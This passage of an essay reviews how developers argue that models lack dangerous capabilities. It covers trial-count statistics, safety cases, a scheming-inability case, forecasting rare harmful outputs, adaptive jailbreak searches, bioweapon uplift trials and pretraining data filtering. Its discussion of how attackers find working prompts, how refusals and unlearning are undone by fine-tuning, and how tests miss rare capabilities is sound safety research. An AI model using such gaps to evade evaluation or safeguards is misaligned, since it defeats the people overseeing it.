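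A reward for correct answers, like next-token loss, does not penalize dangerous abilities unless someone adds a penalty for them. A developer who rewards a model for fixing software faults also trains it to find them, and skill at breaking into networks has emerged from this kind of general improvement without being trained for directly. The pretraining log does not show this skill because it developed after pretraining ended.

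Tools and documents can also add abilities after training, but they do not change the weights. If the retailer connects its assistant to a web search, the model's loss on any fixed set of texts stays the same.

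## The view that repeated testing can support a claim of absence

Many evaluators prefer to test the finished model rather than examine its training log. They give it the dangerous task, or a similar one, many times under conditions that favor success, and count how often it succeeds. The source of an ability doesn't affect the count. For example, medical knowledge raises the score whether the model learned it in pretraining or looked it up on the web.

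Defenders of this approach do not promise certainty, and they point out that no branch of engineering does. Operators of nuclear plants and airliners instead present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) lists nuclear energy, aviation and railways among the industries that use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins (2026) notes that leading AI developers have written safety cases into their policies, and wants them to adopt more of the older industries' methods.

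Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares language model evaluations with drug trials. Early drug regulators took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety, and disasters such as thalidomide followed. Regulators kept using trials, but began to require ones large enough to detect the harm in question and to allow only claims that a trial of that size could support. Evaluators of language models similarly want to claim that the success rate is below a stated figure with a stated confidence, and that this figure is well below the dangerous level.

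There is also a practical reason for this view. A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and Goemans and colleagues observe that developers already rely on inability arguments, often without spelling them out. If developers write these arguments down, outsiders can find the weakest step.

### From a threat to a release decision

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct inability arguments, which rest on tests of the dangerous action itself, from indirect ones, which rest on tests of a skill that the action is thought to require.

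Google DeepMind's published safety case argues indirectly that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model cannot scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals that the developer did not intend. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), DeepMind first argues that a model would need to be as stealthy as the best humans and have a good understanding of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming. It then uses test results to argue that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities. The reviewers found the case unusually open about its structure and some of the ways it could fail. But the test results support the conclusion only if the first premise is right, because a low stealth score would not rule out severe harm if a model could cause it without much stealth.

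Goemans and colleagues set out a direct argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. It begins by defining a threat as an actor, a method and a target, such as a person with no security training who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. They advise starting with the threats that require the least capability from the model, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

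Evaluators can't test a model by having it attack a real power grid, so the next step is to choose tasks that stand in for the threat. Security evaluators often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The argument needs evidence, from experts or from the scores of human players, that a model that fails these exercises would also fail at a real attack.

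In the next step, elicitation, the evaluators study the model's failures and rewrite their prompts. They may also run an experiment comparing how people do on the task with and without the model's help. There is a separate dispute over whether this effort brings out a model's best performance.

Evaluators need a threshold to compare the results with. In the cyber template, the model must not enable the untrained person to do as well as a cybersecurity apprentice, who is one tier higher. A careful developer also leaves a margin below the threshold, in case someone finds a better prompt or tool than the evaluators did. If a 20 per cent success rate would be dangerous, the developer might insist on less than 5 per cent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes a margin in its rules but does not give a number for it. The rules require stronger protections if a model reaches a threshold,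 or if Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it.

Finally, the argument needs a date or an event that triggers a retest, because new tools and new kinds of attack can invalidate an old result. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to watch for new attacks after release and to write down in advance how they will revise the argument. This works only if the developer can still withdraw the model. For an open-weight model, they say, the original argument has to account for developments further in the future.

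Their top-level claim is that the model poses no "unacceptable" cyber risk. They attach no probability to this claim because they think nobody can yet turn test scores into a reliable estimate of harm. The statistics that follow therefore put a limit only on how often a model succeeds at a set of test tasks. Estimating the chance of a real attack from that limit takes further argument about whether the tasks are good stand-ins for real attacks.

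### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose a model has the same chance p of succeeding on each of n independent trials, and it fails them all. The probability of that happening is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a completely clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

> p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

After 100 clean trials, the upper bound on the true rate is 2.95 per cent. The evaluator needs 299 clean trials to claim a rate below 1 per cent, and 2,995 to claim a rate below 0.1 per cent.

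Testing several capabilities can require more trials for each one. If a developer clears ten capabilities at 95 per cent confidence each, the chance that at least one clearance is wrong can be as high as 40 per cent. A developer who publishes ten separate findings and wants all of them to hold can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5 per cent error among the ten tests. Each test then has to reach 99.5 per cent confidence, and showing a rate below 0.1 per cent at that level takes 5,296 clean trials per capability, or 52,960 in total. A developer who will release the model only if all ten tests come back clean doesn't need the correction, because a model with any capability above the threshold has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test for that capability.

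Even a success rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 1,000 successes in a million attempts. An evaluator would need about three million trials without a success to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a million attempts would produce fewer than one success on average. That many trials may be feasible for short questions with an automatic grader, but not for day-long attempts to break into a network or for experiments with human volunteers.

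*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, frames claims of absence as a standard statistical test. The evaluator sets a threshold success rate p<sub>0</sub>, runs n trials, counts k successes, and tests whether the result justifies concluding that the true rate is below p<sub>0</sub>. The test is one-sided because only a rate that is too high would make the claim false. The result can still support a claim of absence if the model sometimes succeeds, but each success increases the number of trials needed. With a threshold of 1 per cent, an evaluator needs 299 trials if there are no successes and 473 if there is one.

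Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential version. After every trial, the evaluator compares how probable the results so far would be at a low success rate and at the threshold rate, and stops once one probability is sufficiently larger than the other. They report that this saves up to 40 per cent of trials on average when the capability is absent. A claim of absence still needs at least 299 trials. A model with a success rate of exactly 1 per cent will fail 200 times in a row 13 per cent of the time, so no stopping rule can declare the capability absent after 200 trials and keep the error rate at 5 per cent. The sequential test therefore saves trials only compared with larger designs, such as those that allow for a few successes.

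Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability included too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. The models may well have lacked the capabilities, but the tests were too small to rule them out at the rates that mattered.

Kaur reached a similar conclusion after auditing eight sets of safety tests, and calculated how much weaker the evidence from a clean result becomes as the harm gets rarer. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model produces harmful output at some rate or at half that rate, and gets harmless answers to all 520 prompts, the number in the well-known public test AdvBench. If the two rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the clean result shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. If they are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the factor is 1.3.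 At 0.001 and 0.0005 per cent, it is 1.003, which is almost no evidence. Kaur therefore defends existing tests for common kinds of harm but considers them several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophes.

### Lessons from ultra-reliable software

Engineers who certify aircraft software met the same problem decades ago. The usual target for an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the formula above, demonstrating this through testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that no feasible amount of testing could measure software reliability at that level. They also argued that running several independently written versions of a program side by side would not solve the problem, because showing that the versions fail independently would take just as much testing.

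Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same conclusion in the same year. An observer who starts with no strong opinion about a system's failure rate, and then watches it run for t hours without a failure, should give it only about a one-half chance of running for another t hours without one. By the same reasoning, a language model that failed 1,000 attempts at a dangerous task would have roughly even odds of failing all of the next 1,000. Around 1970, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had made the more general remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

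Read literally, Dijkstra's remark does not contradict the evaluators' claim, because they are trying to show that a rate is low, not that it is zero. Testing works well for moderate rates. *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) notes that 20 random samples have a nearly 90 per cent chance of detecting a fault that affects 10 per cent of cases. Testing works less well when even a very low rate is unacceptable.

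Evaluators are also in a weaker position than aircraft engineers, who can back up their tests by tracing code to requirements. Nobody can do that with a language model, so an argument that it lacks a capability has to rely much more on tests of its behaviour.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

One way around the sample-size problem is to get more information from each prompt. A single refusal doesn't show how likely the same request is to succeed on another attempt. One request might succeed once in 10,000 attempts, and another once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this probability for each prompt and use it to predict what will happen when far more people use the model.

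Jones and colleagues rank the prompts by their probability p of producing the harmful output and look only at the ten highest. Extreme value theory suggests that, under fairly general conditions, −log(−log p) for these top values should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit that line to the ten values and extend it.

Suppose the best prompt in 100 succeeds once in a million attempts, and the best in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The success rate has risen from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If the trend continues, the exponent will shrink by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, and the best prompt in 10,000 should succeed about 0.2 per cent of the time and the best in 100,000 about 1.7 per cent. An evaluator who ran the first 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have seen no successes.

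Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models with automatically written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing, they mostly calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer from the model's token probabilities, without generating any text. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings, 72 per cent were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. They also found that the total risk could be high even when no single prompt worked often, because the small probabilities add up over many prompts.

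This method improves on counting refusals, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety claim, and the method depends on strong assumptions. The future prompts must come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and the people writing them must not adapt to the model's replies. Jones and colleagues checked the method only on deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test sets, but they note that deployed models process billions of requests a day. The trend line must also hold beyond the test data. If one odd phrase triggers a behaviour and nothing similar has any effect, the results from the ten most effective ordinary prompts won't reveal it.

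### Attackers who choose their prompts

All of these calculations treat the trials as independent draws from the prompts that users will send, but the trials are often not even independent of one another. Suppose an evaluator writes 30 scenarios and has a program reword each one 100 times. If the model fails one version of a scenario, it will probably fail the others too. With a correlation of 0.3 within each scenario, the standard correction from survey statistics reduces the 3,000 prompts to the equivalent of about 98. The upper bound on the success rate then rises from 0.1 per cent to 3 per cent.

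Attackers cause a more serious problem because they look for prompts that work. If one phrasing in ten million gets a model to help with a dangerous task, an evaluator who tries 3,000 random phrasings will almost certainly miss it, and can correctly report a success rate below 0.1 per cent. An attacker who keeps revising whatever came closest to working may find the phrasing within a week. From then on, the attacker and anyone who copies the prompt will succeed nearly every time. The evaluator's figure was accurate for random phrasings, but it doesn't measure how likely a deliberate search is to succeed.

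Kaur makes the same point more generally, arguing that a harm rate depends on both the model and the method of testing it. This dependence can also help the evaluator. Suppose a team of skilled testers would succeed 90 per cent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 per cent of the time against a safe one. A single failed campaign by this team is as informative as about 4,400 harmless answers to a fixed list of prompts that produces harm 0.1 per cent of the time in the dangerous model and 0.05 per cent in the safe one. Kaur chose these numbers as an illustration, and the real ones are hard to find. Measuring how often a team succeeds against dangerous models requires testing it on models already known to have the capability.

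In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when a limited set of tests can support a claim about several settings at once. In their analysis, the number of tests required depends on a measure of how much the settings differ. Evaluators can use this to reason about a known range of users, but someone still has to define that range.

These difficulties help explain why the most prominent joint statement by researchers is cautious. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. It describes the worst behaviour found in testing as a lower bound on the worst that a model could do, and calls for better tests of dangerous capabilities within months.

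### The trial of 153 novices

For biological weapons, the question is usually whether a model makes a person more capable, so the most direct test is an experiment with people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest one published so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models of the time with the safety filters turned off. The people who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

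Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with the models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. The trial therefore does not show that the models gave no help.

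The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measurements from the same trial suggest some benefit. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group, and they got further through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

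To turn such a result into a claim of absence, an evaluator has to say beforehand how much help would be tolerable and then check that the whole interval falls below that limit. This trial would support the claim if the limit had been a threefold increase, but not if it had been a doubling. Even with the threefold limit, the claim would cover only novices using models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

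The choice of stand-in task matters at least as much as the number of participants. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent and multiplied their odds of a right answer by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Models clearly help novices with biology on a screen, but it is still uncertain whether they help at the laboratory bench. Anyone making an inability argument has to state which of the two it relies on.

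### Decisions made under doubt

Anthropic faced this kind of uncertainty in May 2025, while preparing to release Claude Opus 4. Its rules required stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) divides its tests into rule-out tests and rule-in tests. A dangerous model should pass the rule-out tests, so failing them is evidence that a model is below the threshold. Rule-in tests are harder, and passing them is evidence that a model has crossed the threshold.

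In one experiment, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, either with or without Opus 4. Anthropic had decided that the risk would stay acceptable if the model multiplied scores by 2.8 or less, and that a factor of 5 or more would be a significant danger. The group without the model averaged 25 per cent and the group with it, running without its safeguards, averaged 63 per cent, each give or take 13 points. That is a factor of 2.53, which is under the acceptable limit. But the groups were small, and if the true average without the model were 12 per cent, the bottom of the stated range, the factor would be more than 5.

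Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on one of two long virology tasks, above the 80 per cent cut-off for ruling a capability in, and outside experts thought the model increased the risk at certain stages of the process. It also made errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule the capability out and released Opus 4 with the stronger protections. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with a factor of 1.70, kept the ordinary ones. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic was still investigating whether Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, and that deciding takes longer as models approach a threshold.

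This case shows the testing view working as its defenders intend. The rules put the burden of proof on the claim of absence, so when the inability argument failed, the result was more protection. The weak point is that the company set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the outcome.

Around the start of 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted the researcher Buck Shlegeris as predicting that inability arguments would fail within a year. His prediction was nearly right for the basic biology threshold. Developers still use such arguments for more advanced dangers, but with less confidence. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed another of its thresholds, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

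Its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-2, shows the same trend. A model crosses it by giving a well-resourced team the rare expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 placed the model below CB-2 but described the judgement as much less clear than for earlier models. The September system card for Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion with some uncertainty. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and found that most of the case rested on sessions in which people tried and failed to get expert-level ideas and sound technical guidance from the model. Such sessions are slow and expensive, so there are far too few of them to get a tight bound by counting clean trials, and the conclusion depends mainly on the skill of the people involved.

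In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. As a further precaution, it gives the general public the same model under the name Fable, with strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and requires organisations to apply for access to Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement on biology but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

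## The view that dangerous material should be left out of training

Testing starts with a finished model that may already have the dangerous capability, and an attacker may search longer than the evaluators did for a prompt that elicits it. Supporters of data filtering remove or mask selected material in the training text, aiming to keep the capability from forming so that there is no such prompt to find.

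Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue for this view by examining the alternatives. They write that pretraining gives a model abilities "essentially indiscriminately", and that later training mostly makes those abilities usable. Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in the weights, where a clever prompt or some fine-tuning can reach it. Unlearning, or changing a finished model's weights to remove knowledge or a capability, tends to fail after a few steps of further training on the subject. Programs that screen questions and answers work only while the developer controls access, and people have found easy ways around them. Rathi and Radford conclude that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it, so developers should try to stop it from forming.

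Filtering reduces the unwanted subject's weight in the weighted sum of losses by subject to zero or close to it. Training then no longer directly reduces the loss on pharmacology, for example, although that loss still falls somewhat as the model learns English, chemistry and whatever medical text the filter missed. Filtering also helps with untested prompts. An evaluator who sees a model fail 3,000 medical questions has more reason to expect it to fail the next 3,000 if its training text contained almost no medicine.

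### From a definition to a filtered model

The developer first defines the forget domain and the retain domain, which covers the subjects in which the model's ability should stay the same. Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine on the topics in medical exams. It includes symptoms, treatments, medical devices, human physiology and virology, and excludes psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and childcare. The furniture retailer would probably want a wider definition, since it sells cots and its customers may ask about a baby who won't sleep.

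Next, someone has to label sample texts as inside or outside the forget domain. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic wanted to filter out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but had no labelled documents to test their filters on. They used a language model to generate two sets, one of answers to harmless science questions and one of answers to weapons-related questions.

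A strong language model can label a sample, but having it read trillions of tokens would cost too much. The developer instead uses the labels to train a small, cheap classifier that scores every document or token in the corpus, and picks a threshold above which text counts as part of the forget domain. The developer deletes or masks that text and may add other text to make up the volume. The developer then pretrains a model from scratch on what remains and compares its performance in the forget and retain domains with that of a model trained on unfiltered text.

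Choosing a threshold involves a trade-off. Suppose the retailer's corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are medical. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Threshold | Medical documents removed | Medical documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 60% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 90% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 9,900 | 100 | 50,000 | 99% | 17% |

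Recall is the share of medical documents that the filter catches, and precision is the share of removed documents that are medical. Lowering the threshold from the middle setting to the lowest catches another 900 medical documents and removes another 47,000 harmless ones. The harmless ones will mostly be documents that resemble medicine, so biology will lose far more than cookery.

Rathi and Radford usually chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the table, that is the middle row, with an F1 of 0.82. F1 weights both kinds of error equally, which suits an experiment. A developer worried about weapons might accept the bottom row, because missing one dangerous document could matter more than removing many harmless ones.

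### Filtering medicine token by token

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because they could not afford to train models large enough to have measurable dangerous abilities. They wanted to remove medicine while keeping biology, the subject closest to it. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

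Earlier filters had mostly removed whole documents. Rathi and Radford suspected that this missed much of the unwanted material, partly because GPT-2, an early language model, had picked up some French from scattered phrases in English documents. Medical text was also scattered through their corpus. Only about 23 per cent of the documents had no medical tokens, and 37 per cent were more than a tenth medical. Their document classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical, so deleting the documents would also discard the non-medical half.

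They tried two ways of filtering single tokens. Suppose the training text includes the sentence "She kept the ibuprofen in the top drawer of the dresser." In loss masking, the model still reads the whole sentence, but training ignores how well it predicted "ibuprofen". The loss becomes

> L = −(1/M) Σ m<sub>i</sub> log p(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>)

where m<sub>i</sub> is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, and M is the number of tokens that still count. In the other method, which they call removal, a placeholder also takes the place of "ibuprofen", so the model never sees the word. Masking keeps sentences coherent, but a model that reads medical words while predicting their neighbours may still learn something about them.

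Token filtering requires a label for every token, and no large collection of such labels existed. Rathi and Radford derived theirs from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a language model's internal activity at each token as a few active features from a dictionary of thousands. Many features match something a person can name, such as references to health. Rathi and Radford used an existing dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, and had Claude models describe each feature and pick out the medical ones. They then discarded features with poor descriptions, which left 600.

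They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were far more active on it than usual. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which any medical feature was active, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" counted and not just "catheter". Running Gemma over the entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a much smaller classifier. It combines a model that reads from left to right with one that reads from right to left, because whether "virus" is a medical or a computing term may depend on later words. This classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a larger off-the-shelf model.

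To compare filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens, Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters at many thresholds, filtering between 3 and 50 per cent of the text. When the two methods gave the same loss on medical articles, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology articles, so it did less harm to the domain the model was meant to retain.

### A slowdown of 7,000 times

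One measure of a filter's strength is its compute slowdown, which is how many times less compute a model trained on unfiltered data needs to match the filtered model's loss on medical text. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000 times when medical tokens were removed and about 30 times when whole documents were removed.

Efficient training uses text in proportion to a model's size, so the computation required grows with the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, the model trained with medical tokens removed predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the model trained on document-filtered data did about as well as one with 330 million. The 22-million-parameter model is smaller than any that Rathi and Radford report training, so the exact figure of 7,000 probably depends on extrapolation. The gap between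 the two methods is large enough that it would remain even if that estimate were considerably off.

Both filters had a stronger effect on larger models. Models get better at medicine as they get larger, but filtered models improve more slowly, so the gap between them and ordinary models widens. This slowdown does not measure how much computing it would take to restore the ability, though. Fine-tuning the filtered model on medical text needs far less computing than pretraining did, because the model has already learned English and biology.

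Loss may also overstate how well the masking method works, because masking acts directly on the loss for medical tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore gave their largest models multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US licensing exam. The filtered models scored near chance on both. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, but the filtered models' scores in other sciences and the humanities did not drop noticeably.

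They also asked the models ordinary health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Token filtering made correct answers much rarer, by a factor the paper gives as ten in one place and up to twenty in another. The answers were often fluent but nonsensical. One model blamed botulism on bullying, peer pressure and social media, and another attributed the difference between a cold and Covid to air temperature.

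### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

This would worry the retailer's lawyers, since an assistant that knows no medicine may give worse medical advice. Earlier studies also gave some reason to think that filtering would make refusals harder to teach, because they had found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxic requests.

Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with medical tokens removed refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse other requests notably more often. The model trained with masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

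Their explanation is that a model can easily learn to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. Toxic language is different because the same words appear in harmless text. They also found a limit that this explanation implies, which is that small token-filtered models had trouble telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. The retailer could probably teach such an assistant to decline all medical questions, but probably not to decline questions about drugs while still giving first-aid advice for a finger trapped in a drawer.

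### When the labels are wrong

Even the best classifier here disagreed with about 11 per cent of the labels from the sparse autoencoder. Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random to measure how much labelling errors matter. The filter weakened quickly with the first few extra errors and more slowly after that.

A lower threshold can make up for a poor classifier, because it catches nearly all the medical text while leaving some harmless text of every kind. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left, although the most aggressive filters made models worse at everything. When Rathi and Radford used rougher labels, giving every token the label of its whole sentence or document, the resulting filters were only slightly weaker.

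It is less clear how developers will label the text for the most advanced models. The labellers in these experiments were far more capable than the models being trained, and Rathi and Radford point out that this advantage shrinks as models grow. A developer training the world's strongest model has no stronger one to label the text.

Larger models may also learn more from the dangerous text that a filter misses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text for that model. If 1 token in 100,000 concerned a dangerous subject, 10 trillion tokens would include 100 million on it, and a filter with 99 per cent recall would miss 1 million of those. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether models that learn more from each example need more thorough filtering. The medical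 results suggest that filtering works better on larger models, but the largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford accept that the trend could reverse in much larger ones.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

Chen and colleagues tried filtering on a dangerous subject itself. They compared six kinds of classifier, from matching against a list of weapons-related names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with instructions about what to flag. Claude did best on their test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96, but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

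Researchers pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered text and the other on the same number of examples of unfiltered text. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions related to weapons. At the filter threshold they preferred, accuracy fell from 33.7 per cent to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance, or a third.

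Filtering had little effect on harmless capabilities. Scores on general knowledge, chemistry and biology, computer code and prose did not drop significantly, and the mathematics results were too noisy to show a consistent effect. When Chen and colleagues filtered more aggressively, chemistry and biology scores fell the most.

This is weak evidence that a capability is absent. Two-thirds of the measured knowledge above chance remained after filtering, and the unfiltered model had little to begin with. The experiment shows that a filter can reduce this kind of knowledge without obvious damage elsewhere, but not that it can bring a capable model below a danger threshold. Chen and colleagues did not test how much of the reduction fine-tuning or prompting could reverse.

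They also found that a good score on test documents doesn't guarantee a good filter. When they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check what the small classifier had flagged, the two-step filter slightly raised the model's score on weapons questions, even though Claude had been the best classifier in the earlier test. Chen and colleagues suspect that their machine-written test documents differed too much from real web pages. A developer therefore has to train a model and test it to find out whether the filter worked.

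### What developers report about released models

OpenAI gives the clearest account of filtering out material on a weapons-related subject. For gpt-oss, its open-weight model from August 2025, OpenAI reports filtering the pretraining text for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier closed model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper on the dangers of gpt-oss, adds that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related data sets.

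OpenAI's statements about other models are more general. For GPT-5, it describes filters for personal information and for harmful or sensitive material, such as sexual content involving minors. The public summary for GPT-6 Astra describes the training text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers use basic filtering for safety, and also cite documents from Google and Meta.

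Some developers do not filter weapons knowledge out of training data, even when they release the model's weights. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model whose weights the company has released. Reflection filtered out personal data and sexual content but deferred filtering for specific harms to future training. Beam refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests in Reflection's tests, but anyone who downloads the model can try to train that behaviour away.

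Some developers of biological models have been more specific about what they left out. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for the genome model Evo 2 excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the data for the protein model ESM3-open excludes many viral proteins.

Outsiders can rarely check how well any of these filters worked. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the filtering study *Deep Ignorance* (2025), told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the large companies could afford this research but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. She attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright. Users learn little from a developer's statement that it filtered for biosecurity unless the developer also defines the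 subject, reports how much text it removed and compares the model with an unfiltered one.

### Harm to legitimate uses

Critics object that the same knowledge serves good and bad ends. Text on how viruses spread between cells helps both vaccine researchers and people planning an attack. If a filter removes only explicit weapons material, the model may still learn enough general science to work out what was removed. A broader filter makes the model much less useful to scientists.

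Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medical set-up with models of up to 1 billion parameters, and their results give some idea of how much filtering harms a neighbouring subject. In their largest models, document filtering raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.27 and on biology questions by 0.44. Token filtering raised them by 3.04 and 1.01. With both methods, the increase for biology was about a third of the increase for medicine, and the two methods' ratios were also close to each other at the three smaller sizes. Token filtering may still be more precise, since a document filter strong enough to do the same damage to medicine might have harmed biology more. But a developer who wants a model to be much weaker at medicine should expect it to be weaker at biology too.

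Harmful abilities may be harder to separate from useful ones in cybersecurity than in medicine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists offensive hacking and defensive security as abilities that filtering may be unable to separate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

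Supporters reply that most users don't need the dangerous part of a subject. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and vetted specialists an unfiltered one. They concede that filtering is hard to get right when the same information has good and bad uses, but consider it safer than the methods now available for finished models. The case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models, because the developer can't screen requests after release.

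Another objection is political. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that a classifier used to remove dangerous material can also remove a historical event or a viewpoint. Someone who tampers with a public data set could affect other developers' models without those developers knowing. Publishing the definition of the forget domain would show outsiders what a developer meant to remove, but not everything the filter removed.

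### How far medicine can stand in for weapons

Medicine is a large subject with its own vocabulary, and exams test it mainly by asking for facts. Text on building a particular weapon is much rarer, and much of the relevant knowledge may come from ordinary chemistry or engineering. Breaking into a network depends more on skill than on facts. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier looks for text that contains medical knowledge, which is not always the text that makes a model better at medicine. An ideal filter would remove the latter.

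The objection is fair, but the experiments still have value. A small model can't build weapons whether or not its training data is filtered, so testing on a harmless subject is the only practical way to see how the effect of filtering changes with model size. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on dangerous subjects themselves, as does *Deep Ignorance*, which used larger models. The medical results support the claim that filtering can greatly weaken a broad body of factual knowledge. They provide much less evidence about skills, and it is still unknown whether a model can gain a dangerous ability from harmless text alone.

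### Later training that brings the subject back

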